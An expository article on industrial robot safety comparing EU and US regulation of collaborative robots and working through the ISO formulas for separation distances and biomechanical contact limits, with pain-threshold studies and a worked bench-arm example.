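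If the integrator replaced the scanner with a camera whose neural network kept learning to recognise workers during use, the camera would clearly need assessment by a notified body. It is less clear whether this applies to a network that its maker trained and then froze before sale, because the Regulation's main list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A maker could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves, and an authority could reply that the danger comes from behaviour learned from training data, whenever the training happened.

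A learned planner can avoid compulsory assessment if a conventional speed monitor provides the protection, since the planner then performs no safety function. The Regulation still limits the planner, because a control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not make the machine act outside "its defined task and movement space". If software makes the safety-related decisions in such a system, the manufacturer must also enable the system to record data on those decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

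### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI would have applied to AI safety components in machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery.

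The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the EU lists machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can use standards listed under the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations and avoid two separate assessments of one machine, but cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

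Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, does not brake, and leaves no record of why. They argue that the change leaves workers without equivalent AI rules for up to two years, and that the replacement may be weaker. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category.

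The complaint about the two-year gap is weaker than it looks, because the same Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028. They would not have applied to machinery before then even if it had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems, including the notified body and the year of records, start in January 2027. The worry about a weaker replacement is reasonable, though, because those rules lack some of the Act's requirements, such as those on training data, and nobody yet knows how many of these the Commission will carry over.

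### The United States

American law places duties for robot safety on employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, has no standard specifically for robots. Its inspectors rely on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating power during maintenance. They can also use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

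ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American adoption of ISO 10218. The Robot Report described the work on it in February 2025, along with a parallel Canadian standard, CSA Z434. R15.06 is voluntary, and conformity does not give an employer the formal presumption of compliance that a manufacturer would get in the EU. But an inspector can cite the standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard and knew a feasible way to reduce it. An employer can also require conformity in the purchase contract, which obliges the integrator to deliver it.

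An American integrator might thus use the same distance formula and default performance level for the bench arm as a European one, but would sign no declaration of conformity for a regulator. If the worker is hurt, OSHA will look first to the employer, who may not have chosen any of the numbers. The integrator and the robot maker can still face claims under the contract or product liability law.

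### Whether the people at risk have a say

The worker at the bench bears most of the risk but chooses none of the limits in the table. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". Their argument is about the AI rules rather than the membership of ISO's committees, but it is relevant to robot limits because an elected parliament passes the law, while a committee of experts sets the force a robot may exert on a hand.

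In the introduction to ISO 10218-2, ISO says that all the groups it names "have been given the possibility to participate" in drafting the standard. It lists robot makers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as representing the "market players", and employers, employees (represented by trade unions, for example) and service providers as others whom the level of safety can affect.

That answers a charge of exclusion, but it doesn't show who took part or whether they changed any limit. Nearly eight years of meetings is a lot for a union to staff, whereas a robot maker has a commercial reason to pay for an expert's time. Even reading the result costs American buyers at least $244, according to Control Design.

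More union delegates would make little difference to some of the numbers, such as the time an arm needs to stop, because these can be measured. But how much pain a contact may cause, and how much strain a worker may suffer from being beside a moving arm all day, are partly questions of what people should have to put up with at work, and engineers have no special authority on that. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from interaction with the machine, but sets no numerical limit for it.

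Workers can also contribute to the integrator's risk assessment without a seat on a committee. The people who use the bench know they walk round the end of it to clear jams, and an integrator who asks them can include that in the limits before choosing the scanner's zones.

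## Distance limits: stopping before a person arrives

The scanner at the bench must detect the worker early enough for the arm to stop before the worker can touch it. The smallest gap that allows this is the protective separation distance. It grows with the arm's speed, so an integrator can choose a speed and calculate the distance, or let the safety system measure the distance and adjust the speed.

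### Adding up the distance

Suppose the arm is moving towards the worker at 1 m/s while the worker walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. The safety system takes 0.15 s to react, and in that time the worker covers 0.24 m and the arm, still at full speed, covers 0.15 m. The arm then brakes at 2.5 m/s² for 0.4 s, moving another 0.2 m before it stops, while the worker walks another 0.64 m. The integrator also has to allow for how far a hand may get into the monitored area before the sensor registers it, and for possible small errors in the measured positions.

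ISO/TS 15066 expressed this as a sum of six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

| Term | What it covers | Where the number comes from | Bench arm at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | Approach speed from ISO 13855, multiplied by the total time | 0.88 m |
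| S_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | Monitored speed limit; reaction times of sensor, safety logic and robot | 0.15 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | The robot maker's stopping data or a measurement, for the actual load and speed | 0.20 m |
| C | How far a body part gets in before the sensor registers it | A rule in ISO 13855, applied to the sensor's resolution | 0.25 m |
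| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | The sensor maker | Included in C |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | The robot maker | Included in C |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | | 1.48 m |

The position error for the robot is much smaller than for the person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* puts the robot's at about 0.1 mm, which an integrator can ignore. A worked example in *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers (DGUV), assumes 50 mm for the person.

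The method is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, as part of the integration of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists this integration among the main changes in the 2025 edition.

The general form of the sum allows both speeds to vary. If the person starts to approach at time t₀, the robot reacts for a time T_r and brakes for a time T_s, the distance is

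$$S_p(t_0) = \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_h\,dt + \int_{t_0}^{t_0+T_r} v_r\,dt + \int_{t_0+T_r}^{t_0+T_r+T_s} v_s\,dt + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person before braking, and v_s is its speed during braking. Nobody knows in advance how the person will move, so in practice engineers put in constant speeds. With a constant braking rate a, the robot needs a time v_r/a to stop, and the integrals reduce to

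$$S_p = v_h\left(T_r + \frac{v_r}{a}\right) + v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Engineers often call this the linear form because each speed is constant, although the braking distance grows with the square of the robot's speed. Real arms do not brake at a perfectly constant rate, and their stopping distance changes with load and posture, so the integrator needs worst-case figures. The integrator must also use the arm's maximum speed in the formula unless a safety function enforces a lower one.

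### The highest permitted speed at a measured distance

A system that measures the distance d continuously needs the formula the other way round. Solving for the robot's speed, with the position errors included in C, gives

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares its own controllers with this speed limit as the baseline. Its values for a Universal Robots arm are the same as those for the bench.

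With these values, the bench arm has to stand still once the worker is within 0.49 m, which is the 0.24 m the worker covers during the reaction time plus the 0.25 m margin. When the worker is 1.0 m away, the arm may approach at about 0.56 m/s, and at 1.5 m it may approach at about 1.02 m/s. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

| Inputs | Arm stands still at | Speed at 1.0 m | Speed at 1.5 m | Speed at 2.0 m |
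|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench values | 0.49 m | 0.56 m/s | 1.02 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| Person approaches at 2.0 m/s | 0.55 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.85 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| Reaction takes 0.25 s | 0.65 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.81 m/s | 1.20 m/s |
| C is 0.85 m | 1.09 m | 0 | 0.46 m/s | 0.93 m/s |

Raising the assumed human speed from 1.6 to 2.0 m/s lowers the arm's allowed speed at a separation of 1.5 m by about a sixth. A scanner that adds 0.1 s to the reaction time reduces it by slightly more than that. The sensor's resolution matters most, because it determines the intrusion distance C.

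DGUV's guide shows why. A sensor that reliably detects objects 55 mm across will typically detect an arm only from the elbow upwards, so the integrator has to allow for a forearm and hand reaching 388 mm into the monitored area. At 70 mm, the sensor may miss the whole arm, so the allowance rises to 850 mm, the length of an outstretched arm. For someone leaning over a horizontal detection zone, such as that of a laser scanner mounted near the floor, it can be 1,200 mm. With a 1,200 mm allowance, the bench arm would have to stop at 1.44 m and could move at only 0.07 m/s at 1.5 m. The 0.25 m in the bench example is therefore a favourable value and requires a sensor with fine resolution.

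Even with this favourable value, the arm would have to stop half a metre short of the worker, so the bench needs force limiting in the handover zone.

### The assumed human speeds

ISO 13855, the general standard on where to place safeguards, provides the two human speeds, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for arm and hand movements. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary from the German maker of safety equipment, explains that if a calculation with 2.0 m/s gives more than 500 mm, the designer may repeat it with 1.6 m/s but must not go below 500 mm. An integrator who applied this rule to the bench would get 0.55 m at the higher speed and 0.49 m at the lower one, and would therefore use the minimum of 0.50 m.

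A note in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, describes the speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". DGUV, the accident insurers' association, says they rest partly on old studies, mainly of people feeding parts into machines such as presses.

DGUV's research institute has since tested the speeds in mixed reality. Twenty people assembled parts on a real turntable next to a virtual robot, each completing two runs of 20 work cycles. The institute concluded that the results confirmed both speeds, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2.0 m/s for hands. However, Jeremy Marvel and Rick Norcross of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported measured walking speeds above 1.6 m/s in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2017).

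These findings can both be right. Someone concentrating on an assembly task has little reason to hurry, while someone crossing the shop floor at the end of a shift may have one. A laboratory test of twenty people can show that 1.6 m/s is reasonable for ordinary work, but not that workers never exceed it. The ISO standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. If the bench worker trips and falls towards the arm, the calculated distance may be too short even though every component works correctly.

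Raising the assumed speed to cover a running person would make many installations very slow, so the present values are a compromise. An integrator who knows that people hurry past a particular bench has good reason to assume a higher speed there.

### What the 2024 edition changed

ISO kept both speeds in the 2024 edition but revised much of the rest of the calculation. The basic formula for a fixed safeguard is now

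$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z$$

where K is the approach speed and T is the total time from detection to standstill. D_DS, the reaching distance, replaces the old intrusion distance C. It covers reaching over, through or under the detection zone, and the designer uses the largest of the three. Z collects allowances such as measurement error and worn brakes.

The edition also has rules for a dynamic separation distance, which applies when the hazard itself moves. Pilz gives the additional term for when the person's direction of approach is unknown. The term is the distance the machine travels while it reacts and brakes, plus an allowance for any speed it might gain before braking starts. Without the allowance, the term for the bench arm at 1 m/s is 0.35 m, the same as the robot's travel in the older formula. If the arm could accelerate at 2.5 m/s² during the reaction time, the allowance would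 add about 0.03 m.

Other changes affect the equipment. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains that light grids with only two beams no longer suffice for access protection. The beams may be at most 400 mm apart, and the lowest may be at most 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm. In an experiment by DGUV's institute, 41 of 43 school pupils aged 14 or over crawled under a detection zone 300 mm above the floor, but only one got under it at 200 mm.

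For the bench arm, the integrator still starts from Annex L of the robot standard and uses ISO 13855 for the inputs. ISO 13855 uses a different term from the robot standard, "speed and separation control", and its definition includes changing the machine's path as well as its speed. A robot can therefore fit the definition by steering around the worker or by slowing down.

### Which speed, and distance to what

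Marvel and Norcross analysed the ISO/TS 15066 version of the formula and found it hard to program. It called for the robot's "directed speed" towards the person, which they found ambiguous. An arm has many moving points, each with its own speed and direction, and any of several parts of the person's body might be closest.

If a programmer uses the tool's speed but ignores its direction, the safety system may stop the arm while it is moving away from the worker. This adds no protection and may leave the arm in the worker's way. Ignoring every movement away from the worker is also dangerous, because the bench arm's gripper can retreat while its elbow swings out towards the worker.

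Marvel and Norcross also pointed out that an elbow or a held part may be closer than anything the system tracks. Suppose the bench arm picks up a 0.6 m rail instead of a compact part. If the software still measures distance to the gripper, the end of the rail could be more than half a metre closer to the worker than the software calculates, which would use up the 0.49 m standstill distance.

Researchers now usually use geometry to resolve the ambiguity about direction. Parma and colleagues represent the robot and the person as sets of points, draw a line between each pair, and count only the speed along that line. Their controllers have to satisfy the distance limit for every relevant pair. This method still requires a sensor that can locate a person's limbs and a correct model of whatever the robot is holding.

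### Fixed fields and laser scanners

Many installations avoid these problems by not tracking the robot or the worker's limbs. A laser scanner monitors a fixed protective field around the whole space that the arm can reach, and the arm stops if anyone enters the field. The designer measures the distance from the edge of that space, so the calculation can leave out the robot's own travel as long as a safety function keeps the arm inside. For the bench, a person moving at 1.6 m/s for 0.55 s covers 0.88 m, and adding the 0.25 m margin gives 1.13 m. If the arm can reach 1 m from its base, the field extends 2.13 m from the base, even while the arm is working on the far side.

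The protective field is often surrounded by a larger warning field, and the robot slows down when someone enters the warning field. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe robot cells in which the speed falls linearly from full speed at the outer boundary to zero at the inner one. They found this linear slowdown sufficient for those cells, and a safety assessor can easily understand it.

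A speed limit that rises in a straight line with distance also stays within the separation formula if both ends of the line do. The speed the formula permits rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so its curve lies above the line. For the bench arm, a line from standstill at 0.49 m to 1 m/s at 1.48 m allows about 0.52 m/s at 1.0 m, only slightly less than the 0.56 m/s the exact formula permits.

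### Monitoring in three dimensions

Camera systems and 3D laser scanners can monitor a volume instead of a flat plane. DGUV's guide describes a sensor mounted above a robot that monitors a cylinder around the robot. With a total response time of 0.3 s, the required distance from the edge of the robot's reach is 1,580 mm if the sensor detects objects 200 mm across, 1,450 mm if it detects 70 mm objects, and 973 mm if it detects 55 mm objects. Improving detection from 200 mm to 70 mm therefore shortens the distance by only 130 mm, while improving it to 55 mm, which is fine enough to reliably detect an arm, shortens it by almost another half a metre.

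People cannot see the edge of such a volume. In the mixed-reality experiment, participants breached a box-shaped zone more often than a spherical one, mostly at its edges and corners when the floor had no markings. A warning zone reduced the number of breaches, but floor markings alone may not be enough, apparently because participants could not judge from a line on the floor where the boundary was at hand height.

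Continuous monitoring measures the distance between the moving robot and the person. Parma and colleagues report that sensor makers have started to offer certified real-time tracking of people, following a 2022 technical specification for vision-based protective devices, IEC TS 61496-4-3. In their experiments, they combined a camera that extracted 18 points on the body with an Inxpect radar-camera sensor that checked the operator's position.

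A robot can also use sensor data to try to tell people apart from machines. Otherwise, it may slow down for an automated cart bringing parts to the bench just as it would for a person. *Human–Machine Differentiation* aims to avoid these unnecessary slowdowns. But the classification then becomes part of the safety function, because if the software mistakes a person for a cart, that person loses the protection of the separation distance.

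### The cost in production

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* says that robots are usually set to one constant speed, chosen for the worst collision that could happen at the workplace, so they work slowly even when nobody is near. In a survey of German integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, and they named ISO/TS 15066 most often. These are the opinions of people who sell robot installations, so they do not show how much the limits reduce output.

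Bajrami and colleagues measured the effect of protective field size in two working production cells. A large field allows a high robot speed, but people passing by often enter it and stop the robot. A small field causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is set up.

They therefore installed a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. Software replayed the recorded paths against several possible fields, counted the stops each would have caused, and chose the one that would have lost the least time in total. In the cell for which they give figures, this cut the separation distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, about 17%. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

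The camera only supported a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed before anyone changed the scanner, so a tracking error could not disable the protective stop. On the bench, cutting the 1.48 m distance by 17% would lower the arm's top speed from 1 m/s to about 0.78 m/s. The change would be worthwhile only if it prevented enough stops. The 9% figure comes from real production, so it is more informative than most figures in this field, but it covers a small sample of two cells, and confidentiality agreements keep outsiders from checking the data.

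Reported effects are larger in laboratory studies and simulations. Bajrami and colleagues report that Scalera and colleagues cut total task time by up to 60.8% by using safety zones that changed with the robot's motion instead of a static implementation of ISO/TS 15066. The reduction was at most 26.5% compared with another dynamic method, so much of the benefit came from giving up fixed zones.

In a simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot under the standard speed formula averaged 15% of its nominal speed and completed 41 laps of its task in 15,000 s. A controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict how the gap would change averaged 81% and completed 789 laps, though it missed about 7% of its target points. Laps rose nineteenfold, but the higher average speed accounts for only about a fivefold gain, so the lap count is a poor guide to what a factory could expect. The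 result still shows that a robot can lose a lot of time by assuming that every nearby person is walking straight at it.

A factory may not change its zones even after a gain has been demonstrated. Bajrami and colleagues found only two companies willing to test their system. Companies worried about data protection, and the two that took part were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change meant a new risk assessment. In the survey of integrators, 66% expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell that was already running.

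## Contact limits: how hard a robot may touch a person

In the last half metre of a handover, the worker is too close to the bench arm for distance to keep them safe. The arm may keep moving only if a collision would be mild enough, so the integrator needs to know how much force a hand or chest can tolerate and how fast the arm can move without hitting harder than that.

### Why the limit is the onset of pain

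ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification behind today's contact limits, bases them on the onset of pain, the point at which pressure becomes painful. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that nobody has accurate data on the loads that cause mild injuries, and that experiments to collect it raise ethical problems. Pain also begins at lower loads than injury, so a contact below the pain threshold should not injure anyone.

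The German accident insurers, who helped to develop the limits, describe a slightly more flexible principle. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* permits contact up to either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the collision risk in the workplace.

Some researchers think that limits set at the onset of pain are too cautious. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. They expect pain limits to make robots slow, and they call for a discussion about allowing slight injuries. But they know of only one pilot study that examined the onset of injury in several people, so there is little evidence on which to base a higher limit.

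Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, looked for a level in between. They clamped 29 body sites on 40 healthy men in their twenties and recorded the onset of pain and the most pain each man could bear. They defined onset as pain after which a person would still use the robot as it is, and the maximum as pain that would make the person avoid it. They call the existing limits "extremely restrictive in terms of efficiency". That may be true, but higher limits would let factories run robots faster by exposing workers to more pain.

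### Trapped or free, brief or lasting

A contact is constrained if the body part cannot move away, such as a hand pressed against a bench, and unconstrained if it can. A collision starts with a short peak in force (the transient phase), and sustained pressure may follow (the quasi-static phase). For the hand, ISO/TS 15066 allows 280 N during the first 0.5 s and 140 N after that (*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, 2022).

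The shape of the contact matters too. According to IBF Solutions, pressure limits, in newtons per square centimetre, are mainly for edges on tools and workpieces, while force limits are mainly for broad or padded surfaces. For the ball of the thumb, for example, Behrens and colleagues propose impact limits of 180 N/cm² and 260 N. If the pressure is even, a contact area of about 1.4 cm² reaches both limits at once, and a smaller area reaches the pressure limit first.

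### Pain measurements on volunteers

In a project that ended in 2014, Melia and colleagues at the University of Mainz tested the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults at 29 body sites. They used an algometer, which presses on the skin with slowly rising force until the person reports pain. Its tip was a metal block 14 mm square with rounded edges, so the study covered clamping by a small, fairly sharp object but not impacts or contact with broad surfaces.

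Behrens and colleagues also tested those cases, on 112 people and 28 body sites, without injuring anyone. They left out the neck muscle because physicians worried about the nerves beside it. For clamping, an algometer pressed at 1 mm/s until the volunteer felt slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same spot repeatedly, usually 0.05 m/s faster each time, until the volunteer said stop. The team set the threshold midway between the last painless impact and the first painful one. Both devices made contact through either the metal block or a foam disc 30 mm across. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles just before a blow.

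Thresholds varied widely from person to person. For a blunt impact on the back of the hand, the mean was 209 N with a standard deviation of 96 N. Men had higher thresholds than women at many sites. In the team's statistical model, men's threshold for a blunt impact on the breastbone is about 1.7 times women's, but there is no difference between the sexes for the fingers or the back of the hand.

A control group of 11 people repeated the Mainz test with the same kind of block. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz thresholds were on average nearly three times as high as theirs, and for the abdomen they were 335 N/cm² against 49 N/cm². Eleven people are too few to overturn a study of 100, but Behrens and colleagues also found an inconsistency within the Mainz data. A pressure of 335 N/cm² over at least 1 cm² of soft abdomen should need about 335 N of force, yet the Mainz team reported a force threshold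 of 36 N there.

The Korean measurements are closer to the lower values. Park and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 sites and found average thresholds from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. When Behrens and colleagues compared 90th percentiles for men only, the Korean values were about 20% higher on average. Some difference is expected because the Korean volunteers stopped at a pain score of 4 to 5 out of 10, which the researchers described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door.

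Park and colleagues also took 4,050 photographs of the skin immediately after the tests. They found dents in 43.8%, redness in 30.8% and only four cases of scratching. Nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day. This supports the assumption that pain begins before lasting injury, at least in healthy men aged 20 to 50.

Another Korean trial, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024), used a pendulum to strike 37 men on the upper arm and thigh without fastening the limb. A wedge with a 5 mm edge radius typically caused pain at lower forces than a cylinder with a 40 mm radius. The researchers concluded that one force limit per body region may not be enough for robots of different shapes. All three Korean trials tested only men, so they cannot show whether the same limits suit women.

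### What ISO adopted and what it kept

In ISO/TS 15066, only the pressure limits for clamping by small objects are based on the Mainz study. According to Behrens and colleagues, the limits for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces were estimates from the literature, and ISO treated them as preliminary.

KAN (2014), the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, asked the research institute Fraunhofer IFF to review limit values published since 1945. In a later presentation, Fraunhofer IFF (2019) reported finding too few studies of impacts to derive limits from. ISO therefore set the transient limits at twice the quasi-static ones. In the measurements by Behrens and colleagues, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in blunt clamping, so doubling is roughly right overall. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so the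 doubled limit is too high for some parts of it.

Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 took over the contact limits unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The new standard thus still contains the old estimates, although measured replacements had been public for three years. The difference is small for the hand and large for the chest:

| Blunt contact | ISO limit, brief / lasting | Proposal by Behrens and colleagues, impact / clamping |
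|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 280 / 140 N | 250 / 150 N |
| Palm | 280 / 140 N | 330 / 150 N |
| Breastbone | 280 / 140 N | 110 / 80 N |

The impact value for the breastbone comes from only ten women and ten men, and the pendulum hit a single spot, so the value may not apply to the whole chest. But the gap is large enough that an integrator should consider it before relying on 280 N.

In the 2016 specification, ISO noted that the contact limits "are expected to evolve in future editions". DGUV says that the new results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, work on a successor, ISO 15066-1, began in June 2025.

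### From a force limit to a speed limit

A planner cannot use a force limit directly because the force arises only after contact. ISO/TS 15066 therefore models the collision as two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the body tissue.

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit step by step. The robot, with mass m_R, approaches at speed v and compresses the spring until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, which fixes that common speed and therefore the kinetic energy that remains. The rest of the energy is in the spring:

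$$\frac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1}$$

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part, k is the stiffness of the tissue, F is the peak force, and μ is called the reduced mass. Putting in the force limit and solving for the speed gives

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

The specification takes the robot's mass as the payload plus half the mass of its moving parts. For the bench arm, that is 2 + 20/2 = 12 kg. The effective mass and stiffness are 0.6 kg and 75 N/mm for a hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for a chest.

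| Body part, free to move away | Reduced mass | Speed under the ISO limit | Speed under the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s (280 N) | 1.21 m/s (250 N, back of the hand) |
| Chest | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s (280 N) | 0.23 m/s (110 N, breastbone) |

The robot arm may move faster near the worker's hand than near the chest because the hand, though stiffer, is light and easily pushed aside. If the worker might lean into the handover zone, the lower speed limit for the chest applies.

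The speed in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person. If the worker's hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the arm may move at no more than 0.85 m/s. At 2.0 m/s, the hand speed assumed for separation distances, the hand would exceed the limit even against a stationary arm of the same effective mass, so limiting the robot's speed cannot prevent this.

Unlike a simple spring, real tissue stiffens as it compresses and absorbs some of the energy. Behrens and colleagues accept the spring model anyway because other researchers have found that it estimates peak force well. The model's inputs are a bigger problem than this simplification.

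### A hand trapped against the bench

If the gripper comes down on the worker's hand and the arm detects the contact and retreats within 0.2 s, the hand is trapped but the force does not last. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the specification ISO/TS 15066 does not classify this case consistently. It first defines quasi-static contact as contact that traps the body part, and later adds that the force must also last. A guide from the testing company TÜV Austria treats any contact as transient if the person can withdraw within half a second.

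If the integrator treats the hand as free and uses its mass of 0.6 kg, the bench arm may move at 1.35 m/s. But a trapped hand can't recoil, so it behaves as if it had infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's full 12 kg, and the permitted speed falls to 0.30 m/s. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives similar speeds for two commercial arms hitting a hand on a table: 0.26 m/s for a UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a lighter KUKA arm. An integrator can measure the force instead of calculating it, but must still decide whether to compare the peak with 280 N or 140 N.

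Kirschner and colleagues consider it most realistic to treat the hand as trapped and the force as brief. This fits the physics, since the robot's quick retreat shortens the squeeze but does not free the hand during the first peak in force.

The revision has partly resolved the confusion. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 defines constrained and unconstrained contact separately. But in its article on the published standard, IBF Solutions still explains quasi-static contact as clamping and transient contact as being pushed. An integrator should therefore record whether the body part can move away and how long the force lasts.

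### Half the moving mass, or the mass at the point of contact

The half-mass rule gives an arm the same effective mass in every posture. In reality, the mass a person feels depends on which joints can give way. If someone pushes sideways on the gripper, perhaps only the light wrist turns, but a push in another direction may have to move the whole arm. Engineers call this the reflected mass. For contact in direction u, Kirschner and colleagues calculate it as

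$$m_{R,u} = \left(u^T J M^{-1} J^T u\right)^{-1}$$

where M is the matrix that describes the inertia of the joints and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point.

If the bench arm has a reflected mass of 4 kg in some posture, instead of the 12 kg from the rule, the permitted speed rises from 0.58 to 0.93 m/s for the free chest and from 0.30 to 0.51 m/s for the trapped hand. For a free hand it barely changes, from 1.35 to 1.42 m/s, because the hand's own small mass mostly determines the limit. The dispute over the half-mass rule therefore matters mostly for heavy or trapped body parts.

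In this example the rule only slows the robot, but in other cases it can underestimate the reflected mass and allow a dangerous speed. When an arm is stretched out straight and moves along its own length, its joints can hardly yield, and the reflected mass can be far above half the moving mass. ISO/TS 15066 tells users to avoid contact near such postures, which is easier for an integrator to do with a fixed program than with a planner that chooses its own path.

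The rule is easier to apply than reflected mass because it needs only two weights, not a detailed model of the arm. But even those weights can be hard to get. Kirschner and colleagues set out to test four commercial arms and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one. They had to use earlier researchers' estimates for two others and the robot's total weight for the fourth.

### Heavy arms at low speed, and sharp edges

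Thumm and colleagues argue that robots with large masses exceed the force limits even at 0.25 m/s, which many engineers regard as a safe speed for any robot. In the two-mass model, an arm moving at this speed presses a trapped hand with more than 280 N if the arm's effective mass exceeds 16.7 kg. The bench arm reaches only 237 N, but an arm with 40 kg of moving parts and no payload would reach 306 N. The force on a hand or chest that is free to move stays under 280 N at this speed, however heavy the robot is.

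The objection is therefore correct for trapped body parts. As a safeguard, ISO 10218-2 requires integrators to verify the biomechanical limits, but someone who assumes that a slow robot is safe may not look for places where it could trap a hand.

Thumm and colleagues cite experiments on tissue samples in which sharp-edged objects damaged trapped skin at loads within the ISO limits. In a follow-up study of free contact, where the body part is not trapped, critical skin injuries appeared only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher. Software that can distinguish the two types of contact while the arm is moving could therefore allow much higher speeds.

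The specification prohibits any sharp contact. Behrens and colleagues mention a classification that counts a contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. An integrator can choose a rounded gripper, but if the robot's job is to hand over stamped metal parts, the parts themselves will have sharp edges. A force limit alone would not protect the worker's skin from those edges, and the experiments suggest that the pressure limit might not either. A holder that covers the edges would be better than a lower speed.

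The volunteer studies also tested pressing and striking at right angles to the skin, so they provide little evidence about an edge that slides along it. In a draft report on contact with all kinds of machinery, ISO treats sliding contact as a separate group.

### Reading the permitted speed from injury data

Sami Haddadin and colleagues proposed the safe motion unit, a method that does not use the spring model. It uses a database of injuries from impacts with different masses, speeds and shapes. Such data can come from experiments like those Han and colleagues describe, in which clinicians examine pig tissue after each impact. For an object of a given shape and mass, the results give the highest speed that causes no more than a chosen level of injury.

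In every control cycle, the unit takes the point on the robot that could hit the person and the direction of the expected contact. It calculates the reflected mass in that direction, looks up the permitted speed for that mass and the shape of the part that would hit the person, and slows the arm if it is moving faster. The permitted speed is lower for an edged tool than for a rounded one, and it changes with the arm's posture.

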